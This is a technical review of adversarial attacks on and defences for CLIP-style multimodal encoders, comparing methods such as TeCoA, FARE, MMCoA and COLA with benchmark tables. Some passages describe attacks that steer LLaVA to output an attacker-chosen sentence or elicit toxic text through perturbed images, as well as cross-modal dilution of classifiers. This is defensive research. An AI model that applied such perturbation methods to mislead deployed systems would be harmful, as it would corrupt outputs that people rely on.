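The budget used in training sets much of the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet at two budgets and tested it with two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack. These are averages over 13 datasets that played no part in the fine-tuning:

| Method and training budget | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
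|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

When the attack stays within the training budget, FARE is about as robust as TeCoA and loses roughly seven points less clean accuracy. When the attack is twice as large, TeCoA is more robust. The smaller CLIP model showed the same pattern after training at 1/255. Under an attack at 4/255, its accuracy was 9.6% with TeCoA and 2.9% with FARE. FARE's encoder stays closer to the original, which has no robustness, and this may be why its protection fails at smaller attack sizes.

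PCAM distorts the averages. It is a dataset of medical images with only two classes, so a model that gives the same answer every time scores about 50%, even under attack. FARE trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack, which is consistent with giving the same answer every time. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 30.9% for TeCoA and 31.0% for FARE.

Xing and colleagues trained every method at 1/255 and then raised the attack budget. They used the smaller CLIP model, 14 unseen datasets and the full AutoAttack.

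| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% | 3.42% | 0.14% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% | 16.57% | 2.49% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% | 17.00% | 2.26% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 34.94% | 19.01% | 4.15% |
| AdvFLYP with both extra terms | 55.84% | 37.74% | 20.35% | 3.98% |

AdvFLYP leads at every perturbation budget, but none of these models is of much use at 4/255. A model has to train against large perturbations to resist them. Waseda and colleagues trained a medium-sized CLIP model against perturbations of 4/255. With TeCoA, the model kept 21.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, averaged over 16 unseen datasets. Its clean accuracy was 43.3%.

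FARE does much worse here than in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, where the same small model, also trained at 1/255, scored 38.0% under attack and TeCoA 38.2%. The most likely cause is the training attack, which took ten steps in their version and two in Xing and colleagues'. FARE may need the extra steps because, when training starts, the distance it maximises and the gradient of that distance are both zero at the clean image, so the attack has no direction to follow until something moves it away from that point. FARE's place in the ranking therefore reflects the training settings as much as the method.

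### AutoAttack and other norms

For most of these models, AutoAttack lowers accuracy only slightly more than PGD does. TeCoA's average accuracy at 1/255 falls from 33.8% under ten-step PGD to 32.2% under AutoAttack, and AdvFLYP's falls from 36.0% to 34.9%. The exception is TGA-ZSR, which scored 37.9% under PGD, higher than any of the older methods, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. Its PGD score was high because PGD failed to find perturbations that fool the model, not because the model was robust. Waseda and colleagues also found TGA-ZSR the weakest of five methods under AutoAttack, with 10.3% accuracy at 4/255.

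The number of attack steps can matter as much as the choice of attack. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker by changing each pixel value in the image by at most 2/255. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded in 59.3% of cases after 500 steps and in all cases after 10,000. Within the same limit, it never succeeded with any of the four fine-tuned encoders, even after 10,000 steps.

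The comparisons in this section use an ℓ∞ budget in both training and testing. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks may not extend to other norms. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which RobustBench uses for small images, could change 50 colour values by 18 steps out of 255 each and leave the rest of the image untouched. Those changes would far exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. If the attacker spread the same ℓ2 budget evenly over all 150,528 values of a photograph, each would change by only a third of a step, well within the budget these models were trained against. Only a test with ℓ2 attacks could show how much protection remains between these extremes.

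Schlarmann and colleagues tried replacing the squared ℓ2 distance in FARE's loss with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences. This norm measures the distance between embeddings, not the size of the attack. The replacement changed no average by more than half a point.

### How much the contrastive term adds

Most of the robustness comes from training on attacked images, which doesn't require a contrastive loss. FARE has no contrastive term, yet it raises a large CLIP model's robust accuracy from 0.0% to about the same level as TeCoA. Both methods need a fixed target in CLIP's shared space, either a text embedding or the image's original embedding.

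Xing and colleagues separated the form of the loss from the text and images it uses. All four models in the next table include the extra term that PMG-AFT uses to keep the probabilities stable. The last two also include the term for embeddings. Adding this term when the first was already present changed robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

| Training data | Loss | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 1/255 |
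|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with class names | Classification (PMG-AFT) | 33.89% |
| ImageNet with class names | Contrastive | 33.33% |
| ImageNet with generated captions | Contrastive | 36.93% |
| Web images with their own text | Contrastive (AdvFLYP) | 37.74% |

Changing only the loss did not help. One reason may be that the contrastive loss treats images of the same class as mismatches for each other's text. In a random batch of 256 images from 1,000 classes, about 22% share their class with another image. Replacing the class names with captions for the same images added 3.6 points. Switching from ImageNet to web images added only another 0.8, so AdvFLYP's robustness comes more from the text than from the similarity to CLIP's original training data.

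QT-AFT allows a similar comparison, because without its contrastive term it is the same as FARE. Waseda and colleagues tested both at 4/255 and found that FARE's average robust accuracy was 22.4%. Adding a text term with class names raised it to 23.3%, and adding one with captions raised it to 25.8%. Including PCAM again understates the gains, because FARE scores exactly 48.0% on it with and without an attack. Without PCAM, the three averages are 20.7%, 22.2% and 24.6%. Captions also raised clean accuracy from 50.3% to 51.6%, while class names lowered it to 49.7%.

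The gain shrank on a larger model, where QT-AFT averaged 24.7% under attack, below FARE's 25.5%. The order again depends on PCAM, and QT-AFT leads by 24.3% to 23.5% without it. Waseda and colleagues used published weights for FARE in this test, so differences in training could explain a gap of that size in either direction. QT-AFT had a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, with 57.2% against 54.5%.

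Xing and colleagues found that batches smaller than 256 gave poor results, but that increasing the batch size to 512 or 1,024 lowered robust accuracy and raised clean accuracy. Larger batches contrast each image with more wrong captions, so they should have improved robustness if that contrast were its main source. Xing and colleagues suggest that PGD is less able to find harmful perturbations for a large batch jointly, which makes the training examples too easy.

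The choice of fine-tuning images may explain some of AdvFLYP's advantage in clean accuracy over older methods. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the methods after fine-tuning them all on the same web collection, Conceptual Captions. AdvFLYP still had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA on all eleven scores, but FARE beat AdvFLYP on nine and QT-AFT on ten.

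Waseda and colleagues also edited the captions to find out which words matter. Complete captions gave an average robust accuracy of 25.8%, and nouns alone gave 25.6%. Removing the nouns lowered it to 23.2%, removing adjectives and adverbs to 24.3%, and shuffling the words to 24.0%. With 1,000 test images per dataset, sampling error alone is about 0.3 points, so the 0.2-point advantage of complete captions over nouns alone is uncertain. The exception was a texture dataset whose classes have names such as "striped" and "dotted", where captions without nouns raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%.

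## Whether protecting images also protects text, audio and other inputs

TeCoA, FARE and most of their successors change only CLIP's image encoder, so the text encoder remains as sensitive to perturbations as before. Changes to the image encoder also cannot affect a dual-encoder sound classifier, which compares a sound embedding with text embeddings. Protection can pass from one modality to another only if training changes a part that both use, such as the text encoder, or if a fused classifier combines the two.

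### Harmless edits to text

CLIP's text encoder reacts to edits that a person would hardly notice. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) ran 190 search queries on about a million video frames with seven CLIP-style models, then edited each query and compared the new ranking of the frames with the original. Surface edits changed punctuation or case, or added typos. Syntactic edits reduced the query to its nouns or keywords, sometimes in shuffled order. Wording edits replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased the query.

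Tran and Rossetto measure instability as 1 minus the rank-biased overlap of the two rankings. This overlap is usually a weighted average of the share of frames that the two rankings have in common in their top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on. In their setting, each weight is 1% smaller than the one before, so the first ten depths make up only about 10% of the total weight. Instability ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for completely different ones. They estimated a baseline of 0.568 from a regression over all the edits.

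Surface edits changed the results least, though even adding a full stop to the end of a query had an effect. Most of the models ignore case. Syntactic edits changed the rankings more, and paraphrases and synonyms left little overlap with the original results. Reducing a query to its keywords had a larger effect than shuffling those keywords, which suggests that the encoders rely largely on which words appear rather than on their order.

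Tran and Rossetto also asked whether the rankings changed more than the movement of the query's embedding would justify. Their brittleness index is

B = log( instability × D / d )

where d is the cosine distance between the original and the edited query, and D is the average distance between different queries. Suppose D is 0.5. A full stop that moves the query by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2 has an index of log 10, or 2.3. A paraphrase that moves it by 0.2 and causes an instability of 0.7 has an index of only 0.56.

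In the experiment, surface edits had the highest index, which Tran and Rossetto interpret as an overreaction to trivial changes. Part of this result comes from the formula, because instability cannot exceed 1. In this example, an edit that moves the query by 0.2 cannot have an index above 0.92, however much it changes the ranking.

### From retrieval to classification

A text search for images compares one text with many images. If adding a full stop moves the text's embedding by a vector d, the score of an image with embedding u changes by u·d. This change differs between images, so it can reorder the search results. A zero-shot classifier instead compares one image with many class sentences. If adding a full stop to every class sentence moves their embeddings by the same d, all the class scores for a given image change equally and its label stays the same.

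In the batch of three pairs from the first section, the "dog" caption had a similarity of 0.30 to the dog photo and 0.25 to the cat photo. Suppose a full stop lowers all the dog photo's similarities by 0.06 and doesn't change the cat photo's. A search for "dog" now returns the cat photo first, by 0.25 to 0.24. The classifier still labels the dog photo correctly, because its similarity to "cat" has also fallen, from 0.20 to 0.14.

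In practice, changing the template shifts the embeddings of the class sentences in similar but not identical ways, so it can still lower accuracy, as Chowers and colleagues found. Because the shifts are similar, instability in retrieval probably overstates the effect of editing the template. It better indicates the effect of misspelling or rewording one class name, which shifts that sentence's embedding and leaves the others in place.

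Training on altered text helps, mostly against the kind of alteration used in training. In 2025, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues hardened the text encoder of one of the seven models against changes to single characters. After surface edits, this model and one that uses the language model Llama 3 to encode text kept more of their original results than the others did, but neither was stable under paraphrase. Tran and Rossetto point out that the symbols and digits inserted during the hardening are unlike what real users type. The hardened model's name also includes "FARE2", so its image encoder may have had adversarial fine-tuning too, which could account for some of the stability.

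### One-word changes and AnchorNCE

A text encoder should ignore a full stop, but it should notice when "a dog on a beach" becomes "a knife on a beach". RoCOCO, a benchmark built on captioned photographs, tests whether models notice such changes. It adds captions with one replaced word to the set from which a model must choose the caption for each image. This task is closer to classification than video search is, because the model compares one image with many texts. Some of those texts differ by a single word, just as class sentences made from a template differ only in the class name.

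*Aligned, yet distinct* tests a method called FAnchor on this benchmark. FAnchor keeps CLIP's encoders frozen and adds small networks that split each embedding into a shared part and a private part. The private part helps to reconstruct the original embedding, but its training does not affect the shared part, which alone chooses the caption. A contrastive loss called AnchorNCE trains the shared part. Let sᵢ be the shared embedding of example i from one modality, and let the anchor aᵢ be the average of its shared embeddings over all modalities, rescaled to length 1. The loss for that embedding is

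−log [ exp(sᵢ·aᵢ/τ) / ( Σⱼ exp(aᵢ·aⱼ/τ) )^λ ]

The numerator pulls the image and the caption towards their average. The denominator pushes the averages of different examples apart, whereas InfoNCE compares each image directly with the wrong captions. The exponent λ sets the strength of the push, and was 4 in this test, compared with effectively 1 in InfoNCE.

The table gives the percentage of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first and, after the slash, the percentage for which it ranked an altered caption first. The fine-tuned version of CLIP, which has retrained final layers, and FAnchor learned from the same unaltered photographs and captions.

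| Model | Original captions only | Random replacement | Replacement from the same concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.1 | 39.1 / 28.5 | 39.0 / 29.3 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 58.6 | 44.3 / 30.1 | 45.8 / 27.3 |
| FAnchor | 50.7 | 46.3 / 9.5 | 45.9 / 11.1 |

FAnchor chose altered captions about a third as often as either version of CLIP did. The gain comes from changing the alignment without training on perturbed examples, which is rare among defences in this field. The paper reports a similar gap between FAnchor and the same small networks trained with InfoNCE, so the extra layers don't explain the gain, though the larger λ might explain part of it.

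The practical benefit is smaller than the gap suggests. When caption words were replaced with others from the same concept, FAnchor and the fine-tuned CLIP found a correct caption about equally often (45.9% and 45.8% of the time). However, 43% of FAnchor's first choices were unaltered captions of other photographs, compared with 27% for the fine-tuned CLIP. A classifier with the same pattern of errors would be confused by misleading words less often but would confuse ordinary classes more often, so its overall accuracy might not improve.

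### Extra text in fused classifiers

Text can also mislead a fused classifier when every word of it is true. Verma, Vinay and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions*, added sentences to social media posts that mention things visible in the attached picture. A post about flood damage might gain a sentence about the cars and people in the photograph. They call this cross-modal dilution, and generate it in four steps:

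1. Extract keywords from the post and the names of prominent objects from its picture.
2. Train a language model to write text around such keywords in the style of the dataset.
3. Train it further, with a small extra reward for text that makes the classifier choose a wrong label.
4. Append the generated text to the original post.

The classifier concatenates features from an image network (VGG-16) and a text network (BERT), neither of which had contrastive training across modalities. Dilution lowered its performance by 23.3% on posts from humanitarian crises and by 22.5% on Reddit posts sorted by sentiment. It lowered performance more than simpler additions did, such as a random link, a machine-written caption or the bare keywords. Human judges found the text generated for dilution more realistic than that of the strongest rival method.

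These results count against the redundancy claim. The original text and picture are unchanged, and the added text only describes what the picture already shows, so a classifier that combined its inputs well would lose little performance. But the generator learned from this classifier's mistakes, so the figures measure the effect of an attack, not of ordinary users writing more. The test sets were also small, with 955 and 318 posts.

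Verma and colleagues did not test a contrastively trained classifier, and there is no strong reason to expect one to do better. Diluted text is designed to match the image, which is what contrastive alignment rewards. For the same reason, a detector that looks for disagreement between inputs, like the one in odd-one-out fusion, would have little to detect.

### Training against attacks on images and text

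Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, trained both of CLIP's encoders against attacks. Their method, MMCoA (multimodal contrastive adversarial training), adds two losses with equal weight. For example i in a batch they are

L_image = −log [ exp(u′ᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u′ᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ]

L_text = −log [ exp(uᵢ·v′ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·v′ⱼ/τ) ]

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the embeddings of the clean image and its class sentence, and u′ᵢ and v′ᵢ those of the attacked versions. The first loss is TeCoA's, with clean text as the guide for attacked images. The second uses clean images as the guide for attacked text. Zhou and colleagues decided against matching attacked images with attacked text, because neither would then be a reliable target.

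The image attack is PGD at 1/255, with ten steps in training and 100 in testing. The text attack replaces one token of the class sentence, usually in the class name, with one of ten candidates from a language model. It picks the replacement that moves the embedding furthest. The joint attack applies both. The table compares each loss alone with the two together, after fine-tuning and testing on the same dataset.

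| Dataset and training | Clean | Image attacked | Text attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no fine-tuning | 62.28% | 4.59% | 37.24% | 2.42% |
| CIFAR-100, clean pairs | 85.21% | 6.53% | 62.28% | 7.74% |
| CIFAR-100, attacked images | 70.23% | 47.28% | 47.96% | 33.94% |
| CIFAR-100, attacked text | 83.74% | 9.90% | 83.03% | 10.62% |
| CIFAR-100, MMCoA | 81.51% | 59.50% | 75.38% | 55.13% |
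| ImageNet, no fine-tuning | 59.16% | 0.79% | 13.65% | 1.80% |
| ImageNet, clean pairs | 64.57% | 3.88% | 17.61% | 3.47% |
| ImageNet, attacked images | 53.47% | 32.64% | 13.42% | 9.93% |
| ImageNet, attacked text | 51.54% | 3.14% | 50.75% | 8.01% |
| ImageNet, MMCoA | 67.79% | 46.58% | 41.34% | 30.02% |

Training on image attacks gives almost no protection against text attacks, and vice versa. On ImageNet, the model trained on attacked images is no better under text attack than the original CLIP, and the model trained on attacked text still mislabels nearly every attacked image. On CIFAR-100, training on attacked images raises accuracy under text attack from 37.24% to 47.96%, but fine-tuning on clean pairs raises it to 62.28%, so the benefit comes from learning the dataset.

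MMCoA resists both image and text attacks, and Zhou and colleagues argue that its image and text losses strengthen each other. On TinyImageNet, adding the text loss raised accuracy under image attack from 22.11% to 53.97%. Most of that gain probably didn't come from the text loss, because TeCoA, which uses the same image loss alone but with separately tuned settings, scored 49.01% in the same study.

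The joint attack is weaker than it should be. On ImageNet, the original CLIP scored 0.79% when only the image was attacked and 1.80% when both inputs were. An optimal attack on both inputs would be at least as effective as one on the image alone, so the two separately computed perturbations must sometimes cancel out. The last column of the table therefore overstates robustness to a well-coordinated attack.

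The protection for text is also mostly limited to the dataset used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, MMCoA beat TeCoA under joint attack by 11 points on ImageNet, but on 14 other datasets it averaged 21.9% to TeCoA's 20.5%. Under text attack alone, no method improved much on the original CLIP outside the fine-tuning dataset. This is probably because the training teaches the model replacement names for particular classes. If the attack usually turns "truck" into "lorry", the model learns to match "lorry" with photographs of trucks, which doesn't help with the names of aircraft or flowers.

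Some of the text attacks may not cause real errors. If an attack replaces "truck" with "car", a model that rejects the new sentence for a photograph of a truck is correct. In an ordinary zero-shot classifier, the operator writes the class sentences, so an outsider cannot change them. Attacks on text are a more realistic threat when users supply the labels or the text is part of the input, as in a fused classifier.

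### Encoders for sound, video and thermal images

LanguageBind is one of several models that extend CLIP's idea to many kinds of input. ImageBind aligns the other modalities with images instead of text, and UniBind aligns them with class descriptions written by a language model. Attackers can also exploit the shared space. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) perturbed images until their ImageBind embeddings were close to that of a randomly chosen text. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, 93% of the images received the attacker's label. Their average similarity to the chosen text was 0.57, compared with 0.29 for genuine pairs of images and labels.

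Such an attack can also mislead systems that generate pictures or text from the embedding, even if the attacker knows nothing about those systems. An attack on one encoder can therefore affect any task that uses its output. Repairing that encoder does not protect the encoders for other types of input.

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, measured how far accuracy falls for each kind of input. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 2/255, UniBind's accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 4.0% on images, from 70.6% to 7.7% on sounds, from 72.9% to 8.9% on thermal images and from 71.8% to zero on point clouds, which represent an object's shape as points in space. Liao and colleagues conclude that non-visual inputs are especially vulnerable. Their figures for sounds and images don't support this, because accuracy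 fell further on images than on sounds. Perturbation budgets for different modalities also aren't comparable.

Liao and colleagues' defence, which they call calibration, leaves the encoders frozen and puts a small trainable network after each one. Each network first learns to reproduce clean embeddings and then trains on attacked inputs. They compared several losses for the second step, including a classification loss and a version of InfoNCE that matches clean and attacked inputs of the same class. Each cell in the table gives UniBind's percentage accuracy on clean inputs, then on inputs attacked at 8/255. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel.

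| Input | No defence | Classification loss | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | 82.9 / 0.3 | 63.8 / 4.7 | 82.8 / 5.3 |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 34.7 / 13.7 | 62.9 / 61.5 | 43.8 / 34.0 |
| Event camera | 12.7 / 2.7 | 14.1 / 10.8 | 15.5 / 10.1 |
| Point clouds | 71.8 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 61.5 | 49.6 / 34.8 |
| Thermal images | 72.9 / 0.2 | 74.5 / 98.6 | 83.5 / 17.6 |
| Sounds | 70.6 / 1.5 | 40.1 / 48.3 | 63.5 / 15.1 |

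Three of the results for the classification loss cannot be robust accuracy, because they are higher than clean accuracy. For thermal images the difference is 24 points, and accuracy under attack rises as the allowed perturbation grows, from 93.0% at 2/255 to 98.6% at 8/255. Liao and colleagues cannot have run AutoAttack on the complete defended model in the usual way, and probably reused perturbations computed against the original encoder.

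The thermal dataset has only two classes, people and background, so a successful attack always pushes an image towards the other class. A small network that recognises traces of the attack can therefore correct the answer by reversing it. This helps against perturbations computed beforehand, but an attacker who knew about the network would compute new ones. InfoNCE's results look less strange, though its accuracy on point clouds also rises with the attack budget.

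*RLBind* trains LanguageBind's encoders themselves. Its first stage applies FARE to every encoder except the text encoder. The second stage uses labels. It adds a classification loss on clean inputs, the same loss on attacked inputs, and an alignment term

(1/C) Σ_c ( e·t_c − e′·t_c )²

where e and e′ are the embeddings of the clean and attacked input, t_c is the text embedding of class c, and C is the number of classes. The table shows accuracy on clean inputs and under attacks at 2/255 and 4/255, in per cent, for the version trained at 2/255.

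| Input | LanguageBind | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 74.1 / 9.1 / 2.8 | 70.6 / 42.5 / 15.7 | 75.4 / 56.8 / 28.5 |
| Video | 42.7 / 1.2 / 0.1 | 39.6 / 18.5 / 12.4 | 45.3 / 31.6 / 24.7 |
| Sounds | 94.8 / 19.5 / 14.3 | 88.3 / 38.5 / 17.3 | 88.5 / 41.3 / 18.0 |
| Thermal images | 81.7 / 23.9 / 21.2 | 68.6 / 48.7 / 48.4 | 90.0 / 90.0 / 90.0 |

Robustness improves for all four kinds of input, but each encoder was trained on attacked inputs of its own kind. With perturbations of up to 4/255, twice the limit used in training, robustness rises by 26 points for images but by fewer than four for sounds. LanguageBind also handles depth images, but neither study tested them.

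The thermal result rests on only 20 images, because the test after stage 2 used at most ten examples per class. The model labelled 18 of them correctly under every condition. The video figures appear to come from 190 clips, so a difference of two or three points is not meaningful.

Most of the second stage's benefit comes from training on attacked inputs, and the alignment term adds less. On images, training with only the clean classification loss gave 26.7% accuracy at 2/255. Adding the loss on attacked images raised this to 56.1%, and then adding the alignment term raised it to 56.8%. In the version trained at 4/255, the alignment term added 2.1 percentage points of accuracy at 2/255 and 0.4 at 4/255.

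### The warning about sparsely paired inputs

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues expected that using adversarial training to protect multimodal models would make them significantly less accurate, but they did not test this. Contrastive training on attacked inputs treats a perturbed image as a match for the original, which teaches the encoder to ignore small differences between embeddings. Some tasks may need those differences, and earlier work on images alone had found lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Multimodal data are also sparse, and some combinations of input types never occur. ImageBind, for example, was never trained on sounds paired with text and can match them only because both were aligned with images.

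Later results support part of the warning. When RLBind's first stage trained at 4/255, clean accuracy rose by 2 points on images but fell by 11 on video, 11 on sounds and 19 on thermal images. RLBind's second stage recovered most of the first stage's losses, though some of the loss on sounds remained. In the calibration study, InfoNCE hardly changed clean accuracy on images. It lowered accuracy by 7 points on sounds and 22 on point clouds, but raised it by 9 on video and 11 on thermal images.

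The recovery depends on labels, though. RLBind's second stage trains on labelled examples from the same datasets the paper uses to test it, so the model can regain accuracy on 50 types of sound without regaining its general ability to recognise sounds. A fair test of the warning would use new sound classes, just as TeCoA and FARE are tested on new image datasets.

The concern about missing combinations remains untested. LanguageBind pairs every modality directly with text, so it has no indirect links to lose. Liao and colleagues attacked ImageBind but trained their defence only for UniBind. Testing the concern would require repeating ImageBind's training with attacked images and then checking whether the model still matches sounds with text. Fine-tuning only the finished image encoder would not test it, because sounds and text have their own encoders and the match between them would not change.

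### Robust image encoders in language models

Protecting an image encoder also protects larger systems that receive their images through it, such as the language model LLaVA. FARE keeps its encoder's embeddings close to CLIP's originals, so users can swap the encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that preserving this compatibility limits how robust the system can become.

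They started from AdvXL, a family of large image encoders trained on attacked images from the beginning, first with text from the web and then on ImageNet. To predict which encoders would suit a language model, they used an inexpensive test:

1. Freeze the robust encoder φᵣ and CLIP's encoder φ_c.
2. Train a single matrix W so that Wφᵣ(x) points in the same direction as φ_c(x) for each image x.
3. Use the converted embeddings for zero-shot classification and attack them with ten-step PGD at 1/255.

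The AdvXL encoders kept much of CLIP's zero-shot ability under attack. Encoders trained only on attacked ImageNet photographs did much worse, even though they resist attacks on ImageNet's own classes. Robustness learned without text therefore transferred poorly to tasks defined by text.

Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA around the AdvXL encoders. Under strong attacks, its captions scored on average 28 points higher on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, than those of systems that had robust encoders such as FARE's swapped in. Its accuracy on questions about images was 11.7% higher. The new systems also produced much less toxic text when a harmful request came with an image attacked to elicit it, although no one had trained them for this.

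The comparison doesn't show that compatibility with CLIP limits FARE, because the AdvXL encoders are also larger, were trained on far more attacked images, and had a language model trained to fit them. The test with the matrix W even suggests that some compatibility is desirable, since the best encoders were those whose embeddings a single matrix could convert into CLIP's. Malik and colleagues' results are consistent with the narrower claim that a robust encoder needs to organise images much as CLIP does but need not use the same coordinates.

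Training the rest of the system on attacked images cannot replace a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues did this with LLaVA's ordinary CLIP encoder, performance fell on both clean and attacked images. With a robust encoder, the same training raised CIDEr by a further 1.9 points and question-answering accuracy by a further 4.3%.

The drawbacks of a robust encoder can carry over as well. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* compared ordinary and robust CLIP on natural image variations in classification, segmentation and question answering, and the robust version did worse in most cases.

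## Defences applied at test time, and attacks designed against them

Test-time defences leave a model's weights unchanged and alter the image, its embedding or the class sentences before CLIP assigns a label. They need no adversarial fine-tuning and often reduce clean accuracy only slightly, but every prediction takes longer. Very high robust accuracy has been reported for some of them, mostly against attacks that were not designed to counter the defence.

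### COLA

COLA (cross-modality alignment) is the method that Zhu and colleagues proposed in the study that also compared TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE. It assumes that an attack pushes an image's embedding in directions that no class description uses. The text side needs only one round of preparation for each list of classes:

1. A language model writes 49 descriptions of each class. With the usual template sentence, that makes 50.
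2. The text encoder embeds them all, and a singular value decomposition finds the 256 main directions of these embeddings. They form the columns of a matrix U.

For each image, COLA then does the following:

1. Make four altered copies by cropping, flipping or resizing, and embed all five views.
2. Project each embedding x onto the text directions, Π(x) = UUᵀx, which deletes everything outside them.
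3. Give each view and each description a weight that depends on the entropy of its class probabilities, a measure of uncertainty.
4. For each class, set the cost of pairing view n with description m at 1 − cos(Π(xₙ), tₘ), and find the cheapest way to pair all the views' weight with all the descriptions' weight.
5. Output the class with the lowest total cost.

Step 4 is an optimal transport problem. Suppose that an image has two views and "dog" has two descriptions, all with equal weight. The first view has a cost of 0.60 when paired with the first description and 0.80 with the second. For the second view, the costs are 0.70 and 0.60. The optimal plan pairs first with first and second with second, for a total cost of 0.60. If every pairing for "cat" has a cost of 0.65, the label is "dog". With a plain average of the costs, "dog" would score 0.675 and the label would be "cat". Under optimal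 transport, a close-up of the ears can match the description that mentions ears without a penalty for failing to match the others.

The projection has less effect than its place in the method suggests. If the class embeddings lie within the span of the 256 directions, projecting an image embedding shortens it but leaves its dot product with each class embedding unchanged. Every class's cosine similarity then grows by the same factor, as the paper's appendix shows, so the ranking for a single view stays the same. The projection can still matter because the 256 directions do not capture the texts completely and because it rescales each view differently. On ImageNet and its variants, it added at most a little over three points under PGD. The accompanying theory assumes that clean image embeddings lie entirely within the span of the text directions, which the modality gap makes unlikely.

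Much of COLA's protection probably comes from the altered copies. Under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255, test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), an older method that only averages predictions over such copies, raised accuracy on Pets images from 1.0% to 50.3%. COLA raised it to 77.2%. On clean images, COLA's accuracy was 87.9%.

Pets is one of COLA's best datasets. COLA's average accuracy over nine datasets was 46.2%, but only 20.7% with a CLIP encoder that divides images into smaller patches. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy on Pets fell to 29.2%. Zhu and colleagues write that COLA beats an earlier defence, test-time counterattack, by over 50 points at this budget on datasets such as Food, SUN397 and Caltech101, but their table shows leads of 6 to 11 points. In step 3, the text describes giving more weight to confident views, but the printed formula gives more to uncertain ones.

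### Contrastive Spectral Rectification

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that blurring barely moves a clean photograph's CLIP embedding but moves an attacked one's a long way, because the attack relies on fine detail. In four CLIP encoders, 89% to 95% of the energy in the attack's gradient lay in the middle and high spatial frequencies. An attack confined to coarse patterns needed a perturbation budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a fine-grained one at 2/255.

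Their method, CSR, uses this difference first to detect an attack and then to correct it:

1. Blur the image x with a low-pass filter to get x_low.
2. Embed both and compute their cosine similarity. If it is at least 0.85, classify the image as it is.
3. Otherwise, look for a correction δ of at most 4/255 that maximises cos(f(x + δ), f(x_low)) − λ cos(f(x + δ), f(x)), where f is the image encoder and λ a weight.
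4. Take three gradient steps of 2/255 and keep the candidate with the highest value.
5. Classify the corrected image with CLIP in the usual way.

The objective in step 3 is contrastive, with the blurred image as the match and the attacked image as the mismatch. Suppose an attacked dog photo has a similarity of 0.60 to its blurred version. With λ at 1, the objective starts at 0.60 − 1, or −0.40. If the correction raises the embedding's similarity to the blurred image to 0.80 and lowers its similarity to the attacked image to 0.50, the objective rises to 0.30. The class sentences are first used in step 5.

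Both terms are necessary. On general object datasets, accuracy under attack was 51.6% with the first term alone, 44.7% with the second alone, and 68.5% with both. Keeping the best candidate raised this to 69.8%. Classifying the blurred image directly works much less well, because blurring also removes details that CLIP needs.

CSR depends on the attack using fine detail. Nie and colleagues tested an attack that smoothly changes the colours of the whole image, a change that survives blurring. CSR's accuracy fell from 62.5% on clean images to 3.7% under this attack.

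### Counterattacks and prompt tuning

Test-time counterattack (TTC) is the earlier method closest to CSR. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) observed in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image unusually little, an effect they call "false stability". This is compatible with CSR's premise, since blurring removes the attacker's pattern while weak noise leaves it mostly intact.

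TTC adds random noise to each image and measures how far the embedding moves relative to the embedding's length. If this ratio is at least 0.2, TTC classifies the noisy image. Otherwise it runs two steps of PGD, with a budget of 4/255, to move the embedding as far as possible from its starting point. The final correction is a weighted average over the steps, with the most weight on the last. Unlike CSR, TTC has no target, so the embedding may leave the wrong class without reaching the right one.

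Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, correct the embedding instead of the pixels. They flip and rotate the image to make five copies and measure how the embedding shifts for each. When the shifts point in nearly the same direction, the method treats the image as attacked and moves its embedding seven times the average shift towards the copies. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would move the embedding away from them.)

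Test-time prompt tuning replaces the fixed words of the text template with adjustable vectors and tunes them separately for each image. R-TPT makes 64 altered copies of the image, takes one gradient step that makes the predictions more confident, and combines the predictions, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings have close neighbours. TAPT also tunes extra vectors in the image encoder and aligns the statistics of the embeddings. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) lists COLA as a prompt-tuning method, although COLA does not tune anything.

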